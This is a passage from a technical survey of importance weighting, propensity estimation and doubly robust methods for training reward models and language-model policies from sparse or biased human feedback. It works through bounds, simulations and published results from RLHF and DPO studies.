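The problem is worse for comparisons because both responses in a pair came from the reference policy, so the pair's weight is the product of two ratios. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) derives this weight. If the reference policy wrote the two responses independently, the mean square of the pair's weight is the product of the mean squares of the two ratios, and the bound becomes $n\,e^{-2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. At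 a divergence of only 5 nats, 100,000 judged pairs then count as fewer than five.

These are upper limits, and *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that the gap in the inequality can be arbitrarily large. For the response with 27 choices, the limit is 4.8 but the actual effective sample size is 0.16. However, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) argue in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that variance is too pessimistic a measure, because very rare and very large weights dominate it. They prove that if the logarithms of the weights cluster around their average, a sample of roughly $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ is necessary and sufficient for a good estimate. For the 27 choices, this means about 21,000 responses instead of the 630,000 calculated from the variance, although the theorem fixes the exponent only approximately. A developer needs an exponentially large sample by either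 measure, even after normalising the weights.

When the sample is too small, an unbiased estimator can be far from the truth every time it is used. Suppose the new policy writes response A 90% of the time and response B otherwise, while the reference policy wrote A once in a million times. A developer has 10,000 judged responses from the reference policy. In 99% of such logs, A never appears, so every weight is 0.1 and the average is 0.1 instead of 1. In nearly all the others, A appears once with a weight of 900,000, which raises the average to about 90. If users like both responses, the true approval rate is 100%, but the estimate is 10% in the first case and about 9,000% in the second.

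The usual diagnostics also fail here. When all the weights are 0.1, their observed variance is zero and the estimated effective sample size is 10,000, but the true effective sample size is about 0.01. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using the observed variance to judge whether an estimate has converged, and this is an extreme case of the problem.

### A bound for the model that training picks

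A reward model has to do well on average after training has chosen it from many candidates. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, prove a guarantee of this kind for known weights and losses between 0 and 1. If the largest weight is $M$ and the class $\mathcal H$ contains finitely many models, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model $h$ in it satisfies

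$$R(h) \le \hat R_w(h) + \frac{2M\big(\log|\mathcal H| + \log\frac1\delta\big)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb E[w^2]\big(\log|\mathcal H| + \log\frac1\delta\big)}{n}}.$$

Here $R(h)$ is the average loss on the distribution of interest and $\hat R_w(h)$ is the weighted average loss on the training data. Since $\mathbb E[w^2]/n$ is $1/n_{\text{eff}}$, the last term depends on the effective sample size. For the 100,000 judged responses at 10 nats, that term alone is at least 1.15 at 95% confidence, even if the class contains a single model. The loss never exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information about $R(h)$.

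A better proof can't avoid this in general. Cortes and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, some model's weighted loss differs from its true loss by at least $\sqrt{(\mathbb E[w^2]-1)/4n}$ with a fixed positive probability. They extend the guarantee to unbounded weights, as long as $\mathbb E[w^2]$ is finite, but the error in that bound shrinks like $n^{-3/8}$ rather than $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes about six times as much data instead of four.

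They illustrate the difference with a simple classification task in which the training points are less spread out than the target points. When the training spread was 0.75 times the target spread, the weighted method learned fairly quickly. At 0.3 times, its error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples. The mean square of the weights is finite only if this ratio is above about 0.71.

### Clipping, normalising and flattening

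Developers usually shrink large weights, which introduces some bias. Cortes and colleagues extend their bound to any positive replacement weights $u$. The extended bound has one term for the bias from using $u$ instead of $w$ and another that grows with the mean square of $u$.

Clipping replaces $w$ with $\min(w, M)$ for a chosen limit $M$. The square of a clipped weight is at most $M\,w$, so its mean square is at most $M$, and the variance of an estimated approval rate is at most $M/n$. But clipping discards part of the weight on votes that were supposed to stand for many silent users. In the example with a 2% propensity, lowering the weight from 50 to 45 reduces the mean squared error from 0.0248 to 0.0225, but lowering it to 40 raises the error to 0.0258. Cortes and colleagues found that clipping made no difference in their classification task until they clipped the largest 1% of weights,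 and then performance got worse. Replacing similar weights with their average worked better than using the original weights.

Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The self-normalized estimate is a ratio of two random quantities, so it is generally biased in finite samples, but it is consistent because the average weight converges to 1. It also stays within the range of the observed outcomes. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) shows that this bound matters when an algorithm searches over many policies. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with 1,000 possible responses each, and the old system picked responses uniformly at random. The loss is −2 for the best response to a prompt and −1 for any other. If no prompt appears twice in the log, a policy that repeats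 the logged responses gets an estimated loss of −1,000 or lower without self-normalization, although no policy can have a true loss below −2.

Adding 2 to every loss doesn't help, since a policy that avoids every logged response then gets an estimated loss of 0, a perfect score. Swaminathan and Joachims call this propensity overfitting, because the algorithm exploits the weights rather than patterns in the losses. The self-normalised estimate is a weighted average of the observed losses, so it can't fall below the lowest one. In their experiments on assigning several labels to each item, it consistently did better than the conventional estimate.

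The unbiased loss for copies has a similar weakness. With a propensity of 0.02, each copied response contributes $50\,\ell_1 - 49\,\ell_0$, which falls without limit as its reward approaches 1. A reward model flexible enough to memorise which responses users copied can therefore reach an arbitrarily low loss, even when all the propensities are correct. The loss is still unbiased for any reward model chosen before seeing the data.

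Flattening replaces $w$ with $w^\eta$, where $\eta$ ranges from 0, which makes all the weights equal, to 1, which leaves them unchanged. If the developer also normalises the weights, the estimate converges to an average over a distribution proportional to $\pi^\eta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\eta}$, which lies between the two policies. Ackermann and colleagues, who reweight comparisons as the policy changes, used $\eta = 0.001$ for language models and acknowledged that this brings back some bias. With that value, a weight of 22,000 becomes 1.01, so flattening removes almost all of the original correction.

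| Weights | Unbiased | Consistent | Limit on the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | Yes | None, if weights can be arbitrarily large |
| Clipped at $M$ | No | Only if $M$ rises as the data grow | At most $M/n$ for an approval rate |
| Self-normalised | No | Yes | The estimate stays within the range of the outcomes |
| Flattened | No | No, unless $\eta$ rises to 1 | Smaller $\eta$ gives more even weights |

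The table is about estimating an average. A correctly specified reward model trained on votes still converges to the right reward with any positive weights, including clipped or flattened ones.

### Overlap when the input is a text

Small propensities cause large weights, so many theorems assume overlap, meaning that every propensity is above some minimum. This assumption is harder to satisfy when the propensity depends on many features. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that more features usually make the independence assumption more plausible, but they also make it easier to predict who responds, which pushes propensities towards 0 and 1.

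D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, work out how strong the assumption is. They require every propensity to lie between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is now the minimum propensity. No classifier can then predict who responds with more than $1-\eta$ accuracy. If half of the cases respond, the KL divergence between the features of those that do and those that don't is at most

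$$(1-2\eta)\,\log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}.$$

This limit doesn't depend on the number of features. For $\eta = 0.1$ it is 1.76 nats. The divergence is the sum of the information each feature adds beyond the earlier ones, so if the features are the 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a response, each can add only 0.0035 nats on average. A typical token in a long text must therefore add almost no information about whether the user will vote.

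Estimating an approval rate requires propensities to be well above zero, though they can be close to one, and the conclusion is similar. The ratio of the distribution of all responses to the distribution of responses with votes is $P(T=1)/e(X)$. If $e(X)$ is at least $\eta$, the divergence between the two distributions is at most $\log\big(P(T=1)/\eta\big)$, however long the responses are.

The overlap requirement may be less restrictive for votes than it sounds. Whether somebody votes probably depends on a few traits of a response, such as its subject and whether it ends the conversation, and on a good deal of chance. D'Amour and colleagues show that if the propensity depends only on a summary of the features, overlap in that summary is enough. But voting must then be unrelated to approval among responses with the same summary, which is the independence problem again.

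A change of policy increases the variance much more, because the policy chooses every token and small differences accumulate along the response. An average divergence of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 10 nats after 100 tokens. Language models give every possible response some positive probability, so the weights always exist, but they can be very large.

If a developer drops responses with low propensities, the estimate covers only the responses that remain, and there may be few of them. Suppose users vote on 0.1% of messages, the rate at which they attached hearts to messages from Meta's chatbot. Then at most 1% of messages can have a propensity of 10% or more, since otherwise the average would be higher. D'Amour and colleagues instead suggest looking for features to remove from the propensity model. For example, if a random half of users had a larger voting button, its size would predict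 voting but not approval, so leaving it out would make the weights more even without adding bias.

### Why estimated propensities can beat true ones

*Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score* (Hirano, Imbens and Ridder, 2003) shows that in large samples, using estimated propensities can give a more precise estimate than using the true ones.

When 24 of the 1,000 users voted instead of the expected 20, the true weights gave an estimated approval rate of 60%. A developer who estimates the propensity from the same log gets 24/1,000, or 0.024, so each vote counts as about 42 and the estimate is 50%. Using the estimated propensity corrects for the larger than expected number of votes. In this example, it gives the same result as normalising the weights, so the standard deviation falls from 0.16 to 0.11.

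With several kinds of response, estimating a propensity for each kind corrects for such accidents within each one. The two variances, for true and estimated propensities, are

$$V_{\text{true}} = \frac1n\left(\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{y(X)}{e(X)}\right] - \mu^2\right), \qquad V_{\text{est}} = \frac1n\left(\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{y(X)\big(1-y(X)\big)}{e(X)}\right] + \mathrm{Var}\big(y(X)\big)\right),$$

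where $\mu$ is the overall approval rate. The difference is $\frac1n\,\mathbb E\big[y(X)^2\,(1-e(X))/e(X)\big]$, which is never negative. Hirano and colleagues prove that $V_{\text{est}}$ is also the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples without further assumptions. It still has $e(X)$ in the denominator, so estimating the propensities reduces the cost of rare votes but doesn't remove it.

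The theorem also needs conditions that are hard to meet for text. The propensities must be bounded away from 0 and 1 and be smooth functions of the features, with derivatives up to an order at least seven times the number of features. If a frozen language model turns each response into 1,000 numbers, the propensities must be differentiable at least 7,000 times. The result also doesn't help with a log of copies, which doesn't record $T$.

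A very flexible propensity model can undo the correction. Suppose it memorises the log and assigns a propensity of 1 to every response that received a vote. Each thumbs up then counts once, so 10 thumbs up among 1,000 responses give an approval rate of 1%, the same rate the developer would get by treating silence as disapproval.

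## What do doubly robust methods add, and when do they do worse?

A doubly robust estimator starts from another model's predictions, which are precise but may be biased, and corrects them using the weighted votes, which are unbiased but noisy. It converges to the truth if either the predictions or the propensities used in the weights are right. If both are wrong, it can do worse than the predictions alone.

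### A guess plus a correction

Suppose a developer has a log of thumbs up and down and an outcome model, which estimates the approval rate of every response, including those nobody voted on. Let $\hat m(X)$ be its estimate and $y(X)$ the true rate. The doubly robust estimator averages

$$\hat m(X) + \frac{T}{\hat e(X)}\big(Y^* - \hat m(X)\big)$$

over all the responses in the log. A response without a vote contributes only the guess. A response with a vote contributes the guess plus a correction, which is the gap between the vote and the guess, multiplied by the usual inverse propensity weight.

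If voting and approving are independent given the response, the correction averages $\frac{e}{\hat e}(y-\hat m)$. Adding the guess and subtracting the truth gives the bias:

$$\hat m + \frac{e}{\hat e}(y - \hat m) - y = (\hat m - y)\left(1 - \frac{e}{\hat e}\right).$$

The bias is the outcome model's error multiplied by the relative error in the weight, so it disappears if either error is zero.

The previous section's log has 1,000 responses, a 2% voting rate and a true approval rate of 50%. If the other model guesses 60% for every response and the propensities are right, the doubly robust estimate has no bias and a mean squared error of 0.013, compared with 0.025 for weighted votes and 0.010 for the guesses alone. The guesses alone are therefore more accurate in this log, but with 10,000 responses the doubly robust estimate's error falls to 0.0013 while theirs stays at 0.010. Better guesses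 would barely reduce the doubly robust estimate's error. Even if the model guessed exactly 50%, the error with 1,000 responses would only fall to 0.0125, because most of the noise comes from having so few votes.

### When the correction overshoots

When the estimated propensity is only slightly wrong, the doubly robust estimator removes most of the outcome model's error. If $e/\hat e = 0.8$ and the outcome model's prediction is 0.1 too high, the bias is only 0.02. But suppose users vote 2% of the time and the developer estimates 0.5%. Then $e/\hat e = 4$, and the same outcome error leads to a bias of $0.1 \times (1-4) = -0.3$, because the estimator subtracts, on average, four times the error instead of subtracting it once.

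The table shows the bias for a response with a true approval rate of 50% and a guess of 60%.

| True propensity | Estimated propensity | Guess alone | Weighted votes alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | +0.10 | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | +0.10 | +0.50 | −0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | +0.10 | +1.50 | −0.30 |

An estimated propensity that is too high never makes the bias larger than that of the guess, because the correction has the right sign but is too small. The bias is always larger than the guess's when the estimate is below half the true value. Such an underestimate is easy to make when few users vote, since the error in the last row is only 1.5 percentage points.

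### Training a reward model this way

The same formula works for a training loss because cross-entropy is linear in the label. A developer can therefore train the reward model on corrected labels instead of votes. With a guess of 0.6 and an estimated propensity of 0.1, an unrated response gets the label 0.6, a thumbs up gets 4.6 and a thumbs down gets −5.4. With labels this far outside the range from 0 to 1, a flexible reward model can lower its loss by memorising individual votes, just as it can with the unbiased loss for copies.

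There is also a less obvious cost. With weighted votes, wrong propensities do no lasting harm to a reward model that can fit every approval rate. A doubly robust loss doesn't have this property. With enough data, its reward is the true approval rate plus the bias above. Suppose users approve of 90% of dialogue replies and vote on 10% of them, while the developer estimates a propensity of 20% and has an outcome model that guesses 60%. Weighted votes lead to a reward of 0.90. The doubly robust loss leads to

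$$0.6 + \frac{0.1}{0.2}\,(0.9 - 0.6) = 0.75.$$

This can only happen if the outcome model is wrong, for example because it is cruder than the reward model or comes from other data. But a developer who adds an outcome model to protect against wrong propensities may introduce a new error. The protection is more useful when the reward model can't fit everything, or when the developer wants a single average such as an overall approval rate.

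### Two wrong models in a simulation

The best-known warning comes from Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*. They simulated a survey in which half of the outcomes were missing, basing it loosely on a study of dieting and body mass among high-school students. Each simulated person had four independent, normally distributed features $z_1,\dots,z_4$. The outcome was

$$210 + 27.4\,z_1 + 13.7\,(z_2+z_3+z_4) + \text{noise},$$

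with noise of variance 1, and the probability of observing it was

$$\sigma(-z_1 + 0.5\,z_2 - 0.25\,z_3 - 0.1\,z_4).$$

The true mean was 210, but people with observed outcomes averaged 200.

To make both models wrong, the researchers replaced the four features with nonlinear transformations, such as $e^{z_1/2}$, and fitted ordinary linear and logistic regressions to those. An analyst would have had little reason to suspect that the models were wrong. In a sample of 200, the linear regression explained 81% of the variance in the observed outcomes, and each wrong model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of its correct counterpart.

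They then drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 people each and calculated the root mean squared error of several estimators.

| Estimator | Both models right | Only propensities right | Only outcome model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression alone | 1.17 | 1.72 | 1.17 | 1.72 |
| Normalised weights alone | 1.81 | 1.81 | 12.10 | 12.10 |
| Doubly robust: guess plus correction | 1.17 | 1.75 | 1.49 | 157.21 |
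| Doubly robust: weighted regression | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 3.33 |
| Doubly robust: regression with propensity categories | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 2.10 |

The first three columns agree with the theory. In the last column, the standard doubly robust estimator does far worse than averaging the observed outcomes, which gives an answer about 10 too low. A few samples with enormous weights cause much of this, but the typical result is also poor, with a median error of 5.32 compared with 1.15 for regression alone. More data doesn't help, since the root mean squared error is only 13 in samples of 200.

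Of the other two doubly robust estimators, one fits the outcome model with inverse propensity weights and then averages its predictions. The other sorts people into five groups by estimated propensity and adds a separate adjustment for each group to the regression, so a tiny propensity only places someone in the lowest group. Both avoid the first estimator's severe failure, but regression alone still does better than either when the outcome and propensity models are both wrong. Kang and Schafer found no way to use the wrong propensities to reduce the regression's bias, and concluded that using two wrong models isn't necessarily better than using one.

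### How general is the warning?

In one of the replies published in the same issue, *Comment*, Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) objected that the simulation happened to favour regression. Two of them, James Robins and Andrea Rotnitzky, had helped develop doubly robust methods. The group pointed out that the original features predict the outcome almost perfectly, and that the wrong regression happened to extrapolate well to the people with missing outcomes. When they reversed the simulation, hiding the outcomes that had been visible and revealing the others, every doubly robust estimator they considered beat regression in bias and mean squared error.

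This objection to the ranking seems fair, but it doesn't make the standard estimator safe. Robins and Naisyin Wang had warned in 2000 that the estimator could vary a lot when the weights varied a lot. The 2007 reply agrees that no estimator can be guaranteed to work well in that situation, and that the data usually can't show whether regression or a doubly robust method will do better. It recommends either not estimating the mean or reporting how much the answer changes under different models. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, relate the debate to a divide between statisticians who prefer to model outcomes and those who prefer to use weights.

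Robins and colleagues also noticed that ordinary regression is doubly robust in an unusual sense. Least squares makes the residuals sum to zero when multiplied by any linear function of the features. If the true inverse propensity is such a function, the correction term is already zero, and regression gives a consistent estimate even if the outcome isn't linear in the features. Nobody would normally choose this propensity model, since it allows probabilities above 1, but it shows that calling an estimator "doubly robust" means little unless the two models are specified.

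Their main proposal was to require boundedness, meaning that an estimate must stay within the possible range. They write that boundedness matters more than unbiasedness when weights vary greatly. In one of their simulated samples of 1,000, a person with an observed outcome had an estimated propensity below 1/17,000. If the outcome had been approval and this person had approved, they alone would have raised the unnormalised weighted estimate of the approval rate above 1,700%. The researchers also prove that for a yes-or-no outcome, no exactly unbiased estimator can be guaranteed to stay within the range of the observed outcomes, even with known propensities.

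They describe two ways to get a bounded estimator that is still doubly robust:

- Fit the outcome model so that its weighted residuals sum to zero, then average its predictions. With a logistic outcome model, the average has to lie between 0 and 1.
- Adjust the propensities so that the doubly robust estimate becomes a normalised weighted average of observed outcomes, which has to lie between the lowest and the highest.

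In their repeat of the simulation with both models wrong, the standard estimator had a root mean squared error of 84, compared with 157 in the original. The difference suggests that the result depends heavily on a few extreme samples. The new estimators had errors between 2.8 and 3.8, compared with 1.7 for regression. When only the propensities were right, the new estimators did better than regression, with errors between 1.3 and 1.4.

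Later estimators continued in this direction. Zhiqiang Tan published a bounded and efficient doubly robust estimator in 2010. Kosuke Imai and Marc Ratkovic (2014) chose propensities that make the weighted sample resemble the whole population in its recorded features, which limits how much a poorly fitting propensity model distorts the sample. Karel Vermeulen and Stijn Vansteelandt (2015) fitted the two models to reduce the bias when both are wrong. These methods mostly fix the instability, but they can't generally make an estimate consistent when neither model is right.

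### Cross-fitting and the product of errors

A flexible outcome model can also memorise the votes in the log. Then $Y^* - \hat m(X)$ is zero for every response with a vote, so the correction is zero and the estimate is just the model's average prediction, however bad its predictions are for responses without votes.

Cross-fitting prevents this. A developer splits the log into, say, five parts, trains both models on four of them, and uses the models to produce guesses and propensities for the fifth, whose votes weren't used in training. The developer repeats this until each part has been held out once, then averages the corrected values over the whole log. This uses every vote without letting any vote correct a guess it helped to produce. *Double/debiased machine learning for treatment and structural parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2018) made cross-fitting a standard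 way to use machine learning for such estimates.

Their analysis also relaxes the requirement that one model be exactly right. With cross-fitting, the bias of the average is the average of $(\hat m - y)(1 - e/\hat e)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most the product of two root mean squared errors, one for the outcome model and one for the relative weights. The random error of the estimate shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. The bias becomes negligible in comparison if

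$$\lVert \hat m - y\rVert \cdot \lVert 1 - e/\hat e\rVert = o\big(n^{-1/2}\big),$$

which means that the product shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$. It is enough for both errors to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

For example, suppose both errors equal $n^{-1/3}$. With a million responses, each is 0.01, so their product is 0.0001, while the random error is about 0.001. The outcome model alone could have a bias of 0.01, ten times the random error. Doubly robust methods can therefore produce a very accurate average from two mediocre models, provided the models' errors shrink as data grows.

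If one model never improves, the advantage is smaller. Suppose the propensity error stays at 0.1 while the outcome error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$. At a million responses, the product is 0.001, about the size of the random error, and beyond that it shrinks more slowly than the random error does. The estimate still converges because the outcome model does, but an ordinary confidence interval would miss the true value more and more often as the number of responses grows.

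### A different propensity: who wrote the response

Doubly robust methods for language models mostly deal with another kind of propensity. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) starts from comparisons in which a judge has picked one of two responses from a reference policy. Every comparison has a label, so there is no need to correct for users who gave no feedback. But the data don't include the judge's opinion of responses that a new policy would generate.

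They estimate the total preference, the probability that a judge prefers a response from the new policy $\pi$ to one from the reference policy. The propensity is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)$, the probability that the reference policy writes response $a$ to prompt $q$. A developer who generated the responses with its own model can calculate this exactly. If the responses came from an unknown mixture of models, the developer has to estimate it, usually by training another language model to imitate them.

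The outcome model is a preference model $\hat g(q,a,a')$, which estimates the probability that a judge prefers $a$ to $a'$. For a comparison between $a_1$ and $a_2$, let $Z$ be 1 if the judge picked $a_1$ and 0 otherwise. Writing $w_k = \pi(a_k \mid q)/\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid q)$ for the importance weights, the estimating function is

$$\psi = \frac12\sum_{k=1}^{2} \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(q,a,a_k)\big] + \frac12\,(w_1 - w_2)\big(Z - \hat g(q,a_1,a_2)\big).$$

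The first part is a guess, made by using the preference model to compare fresh responses from the new policy with the two old ones. The second part corrects the guess with the judge's actual choice. Suppose the preference model gave $a_1$ a 60% chance of being picked and the judge picked it, so the residual is 0.4. If the new policy is twice as likely as the reference policy to write $a_1$ and half as likely to write $a_2$, the correction is $\frac12 \times 1.5 \times 0.4 = 0.3$.

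Averaging $\psi$ over the comparisons gives an estimate of the total preference. Doubly robust preference optimisation searches for the policy that maximises this estimate minus a KL penalty. It doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model, because $\hat g$ can be any preference model, including one in which people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

If the reference policy is known exactly, the estimate is consistent no matter how bad the preference model is. Kang and Schafer report that survey statisticians, who also know their propensities, call such estimators just "robust".

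But this doesn't cover which users react. When only some pairs in a log get a judgment, the weights would also need to be divided by the probability of a judgment, which a developer may not know even if they know $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ perfectly.

### What the bounds say

Let $\delta_g$ be the root mean squared error of the preference model, and $\delta_\pi$ that of the ratio $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which should equal 1. Xu and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the estimated total preference is

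$$V_{\text{eff}} + O\!\left(\frac{\delta_g}{n}\right) + O\!\left(\frac{\delta_\pi}{n}\right) + O\big(\delta_\pi^2\,\delta_g^2\big).$$

Here $V_{\text{eff}}$ is the lowest variance attainable in large samples, and it shrinks like $1/n$. The next two terms are extra variance, and the last is the squared bias, which doesn't shrink with more comparisons unless the models improve. The theorem assumes that the two models were trained on separate data, which cross-fitting can provide.

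For the learned policy, the researchers bound the performance gap, the difference in total preference between the best policy in the class being searched and the one that training finds:

$$\text{Gap}(\hat\pi) = O\!\left(\beta + \sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} + \frac{v}{n} + \delta_\pi\,\delta_g\right).$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, and $v$ measures the complexity of the policy class. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, a similar bound applies to lost reward. The corresponding bound for ordinary RLHF contains the full error of the reward model instead of a product. The bound for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, contains the full error of the reference policy.

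Multiplying an error by the error in the weight reduces it only if the error in the weight is small, and for a long text it may not be. If the estimated reference policy gives each of 100 tokens a probability that is 2% too low, the probability of the whole response is 87% too low and its weight is 7.5 times too large. The correction then overshoots by more than it did in the example with a propensity of 0.5%.

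The theorems also assume coverage, meaning that $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi/\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never exceed some constant. For the performance gap, this has to hold for every policy in the class. The main bounds omit the constant, which is $1/\epsilon$ in the proofs and multiplies both the product of errors and the main sampling term. For the previous section's response with 27 choices, the largest ratio is $(0.9/0.5)^{27}$, or about 7.8 million. Even with both errors at 0.01, the bound on the bias is then on the order of 780, although the bias can't exceed 1. A fixed constant doesn't change the asymptotic result, but it can make the bound useless for any real log.

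### Testing the four combinations

Xu and colleagues tested their estimator on a task with a known answer. They trained a small language model on film reviews from the IMDb dataset and used it as the reference policy. The judge was a sentiment classifier that preferred positive reviews. They then trained a new policy with DPO and generated many reviews, finding that the judge would prefer the new policy's reviews to the reference policy's with probability 0.681.

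The wrong preference model returned a random number between 0 and 1, and the wrong reference policy was the language model before its training on reviews. Over 500 simulations, the estimator's error was much larger when both were wrong than when at least one was correct, and it improved little after 800 comparisons. With both correct, the error was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons.

They repeated the test with a language model of seven billion parameters, which gave these mean squared errors:

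| Models | 500 comparisons | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Wrong reference policy | 0.067 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| Both wrong | 0.265 | 0.069 | 0.043 | 0.046 |

Having one right model clearly helps. But when the preference model is wrong and the reference policy is right, the error stops falling at about 0.017, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.13 in the estimated probability. Under the theorem, it should fall to zero. A likely reason is that the researchers clipped the weights, at 100 when the reference policy was right and at 40 when it was wrong. Clipping makes a weight wrong even if the propensity behind it is correct.

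### Win rates and clipped weights

For training policies, Xu and colleagues clipped the weights much more tightly, to between 0.04 and 2.5. If a new policy makes each token just 1% more likely, the weight of a response passes 2.5 after 93 tokens. A response that should have a weight of 100 gets only a fortieth of its correction. Clipping limits the variance, but it makes the policy depend more on the preference model, and the proof of double robustness no longer applies to the method as implemented.

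The resulting policies did well at summarising Reddit posts when GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries. The reference policy was probably wrong in this test, because its developers had trained it on a filtered version of the data. With a Bradley–Terry preference model, the doubly robust method won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons against seven variants of DPO, and it also clearly beat ordinary DPO and RLHF.

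Results on dialogue were more mixed. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the version with a Bradley–Terry model won 57% of comparisons against ordinary RLHF but only matched DPO. A version with a more general preference model did best on prompts from the same dataset. On a separate set of general instructions, it won about 85% of comparisons against the model it had started from. Two DPO variants designed for noisy labels did about as well, and a third, Dr. DPO, won 91%. Xu and colleagues suggest that their method would improve with a preference model that accounts for label noise. This is plausible, but it also means that the choice of preference model still matters a good deal, even though the method is designed to tolerate a wrong one.

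### Using the second model to reduce variance

Four of the same researchers also worked on a method in which double robustness is a by-product. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the reference policy is known or very nearly so. It addresses the risk that the reward model is too simple or that people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

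Variance-reduced preference optimisation first trains an auxiliary preference model, which can be more complex than the reward model. Let $\ell_\theta(a_1,a_2,Z)$ be the ordinary loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on one comparison. Let $\hat\ell_\theta(a_1,a_2)$ be the loss that the auxiliary model expects before seeing the judge's choice. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the new loss averages

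$$\ell_\theta(a_1,a_2,Z) \;-\; \hat\ell_\theta(a_1,a_2) \;+\; \mathbb E_{a_1',a_2' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat\ell_\theta(a_1',a_2')\big]$$

over the comparisons. The last term uses fresh pairs of responses, which the reference policy can supply without any human labels. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is right, fresh and judged pairs come from the same distribution, so the last two terms cancel on average and the target doesn't change. In a particular dataset they don't cancel exactly, and the difference corrects for accidents in which responses the reference policy happened to write.

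This is again a guess plus a correction, but every judged pair has a weight of 1, so no weight can become very large. However, the reward model still learns to fit responses from the reference policy, not from the policy that training will produce.

If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is wrong but the auxiliary model is right, the first two terms cancel on average, and the reward model learns from pairs that are labeled correctly but have the wrong distribution. As with wrong propensity weights on votes, a correctly specified reward model still reaches the right answer, but a misspecified one generally doesn't. Double robustness therefore holds only when the reward model is correctly specified, although the method was designed mainly for misspecified models.

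Lower variance is the main benefit. With $\hat\theta$ for the ordinary estimate and $\tilde\theta$ for the new one, Ye and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) - \mathrm{Var}(\tilde\theta) = \frac1n A^{-1} H A^{-1} + O\!\left(\frac{d^{3/2}}{n^{3/2}\lambda^2}\right) + O\!\left(\frac{\lVert p_\eta - p^*\rVert_\infty^2}{n\,\lambda^2}\right).$$

The matrix $A$ describes the curvature of the average loss, $\lambda$ is its smallest eigenvalue and $d$ is the number of parameters. $H$ has no negative eigenvalues, so the first term is never harmful. The last term depends on the largest gap between the auxiliary model $p_\eta$ and the true preferences $p^*$. If that gap stays the same, the last term also shrinks like $1/n$, so a poor auxiliary model could cancel the benefit.

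The first term is zero when the reward model is correctly specified, so the method has an advantage in large samples only when that model is wrong. Even then, both methods converge to the same parameters, the best that model allows. In the earlier example, where the reward model scores only length, variance reduction would estimate the scores for short and long responses more precisely, but the model would still score short answers to factual questions above long ones. The theorem also suits small models better than large ones. With a billion parameters and 100,000 comparisons, $(d/n)^{3/2}$ is a million, so the middle term could be much larger than the others.

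The experiments are still encouraging. In a film review task where the best possible reward was 1, policies reached about 0.95 when both auxiliary models were right, between 0.80 and 0.95 when one was right, and less than 0.80 when neither was. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the method won 78–81% of comparisons against DPO and 53–64% against Dr. DPO, depending on how randomly the policies chose their words. It also won 81–84% against a version of DPO with the same basic loss but without the two extra terms, so that loss doesn't explain the gains. On the Reddit summaries, where the reference policy was wrong, it still beat DPO, but by less. However, win rates don't measure variance directly, and a more capable auxiliary model might help in other ways.

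### When neither model is identified

Two models give no protection if they share a false assumption. In the earlier log with 40 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down, 800 of the 1,000 users were satisfied, but dissatisfied users voted more often. An outcome model that fits these votes perfectly estimates an approval rate of 50%, and a propensity model that fits perfectly estimates that 8% of users vote. The doubly robust estimate is

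$$0.5 + \frac{1}{1000}\left(40 \times \frac{1-0.5}{0.08} + 40 \times \frac{0-0.5}{0.08}\right) = 0.5.$$

The true approval rate is 80%. The corrections cancel because the outcome model's predictions match the votes. The model was fit to voters and was wrong only about people who didn't vote. Cross-fitting and more data wouldn't change this. Kang and Schafer state that doubly robust methods assume outcomes are missing at random given the features, and that this assumption is unrealistic in many applications.

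A log of copies is worse still, because it doesn't record $T$, and the correction needs to know which users were ready to act. Wang and colleagues nevertheless include doubly robust baselines in their tests of ImplicitRM. A developer might try to avoid the problem by comparing actual copies with the number that the two models predict. The predicted copying rate is $\hat e\,\hat m$, so the estimator would be

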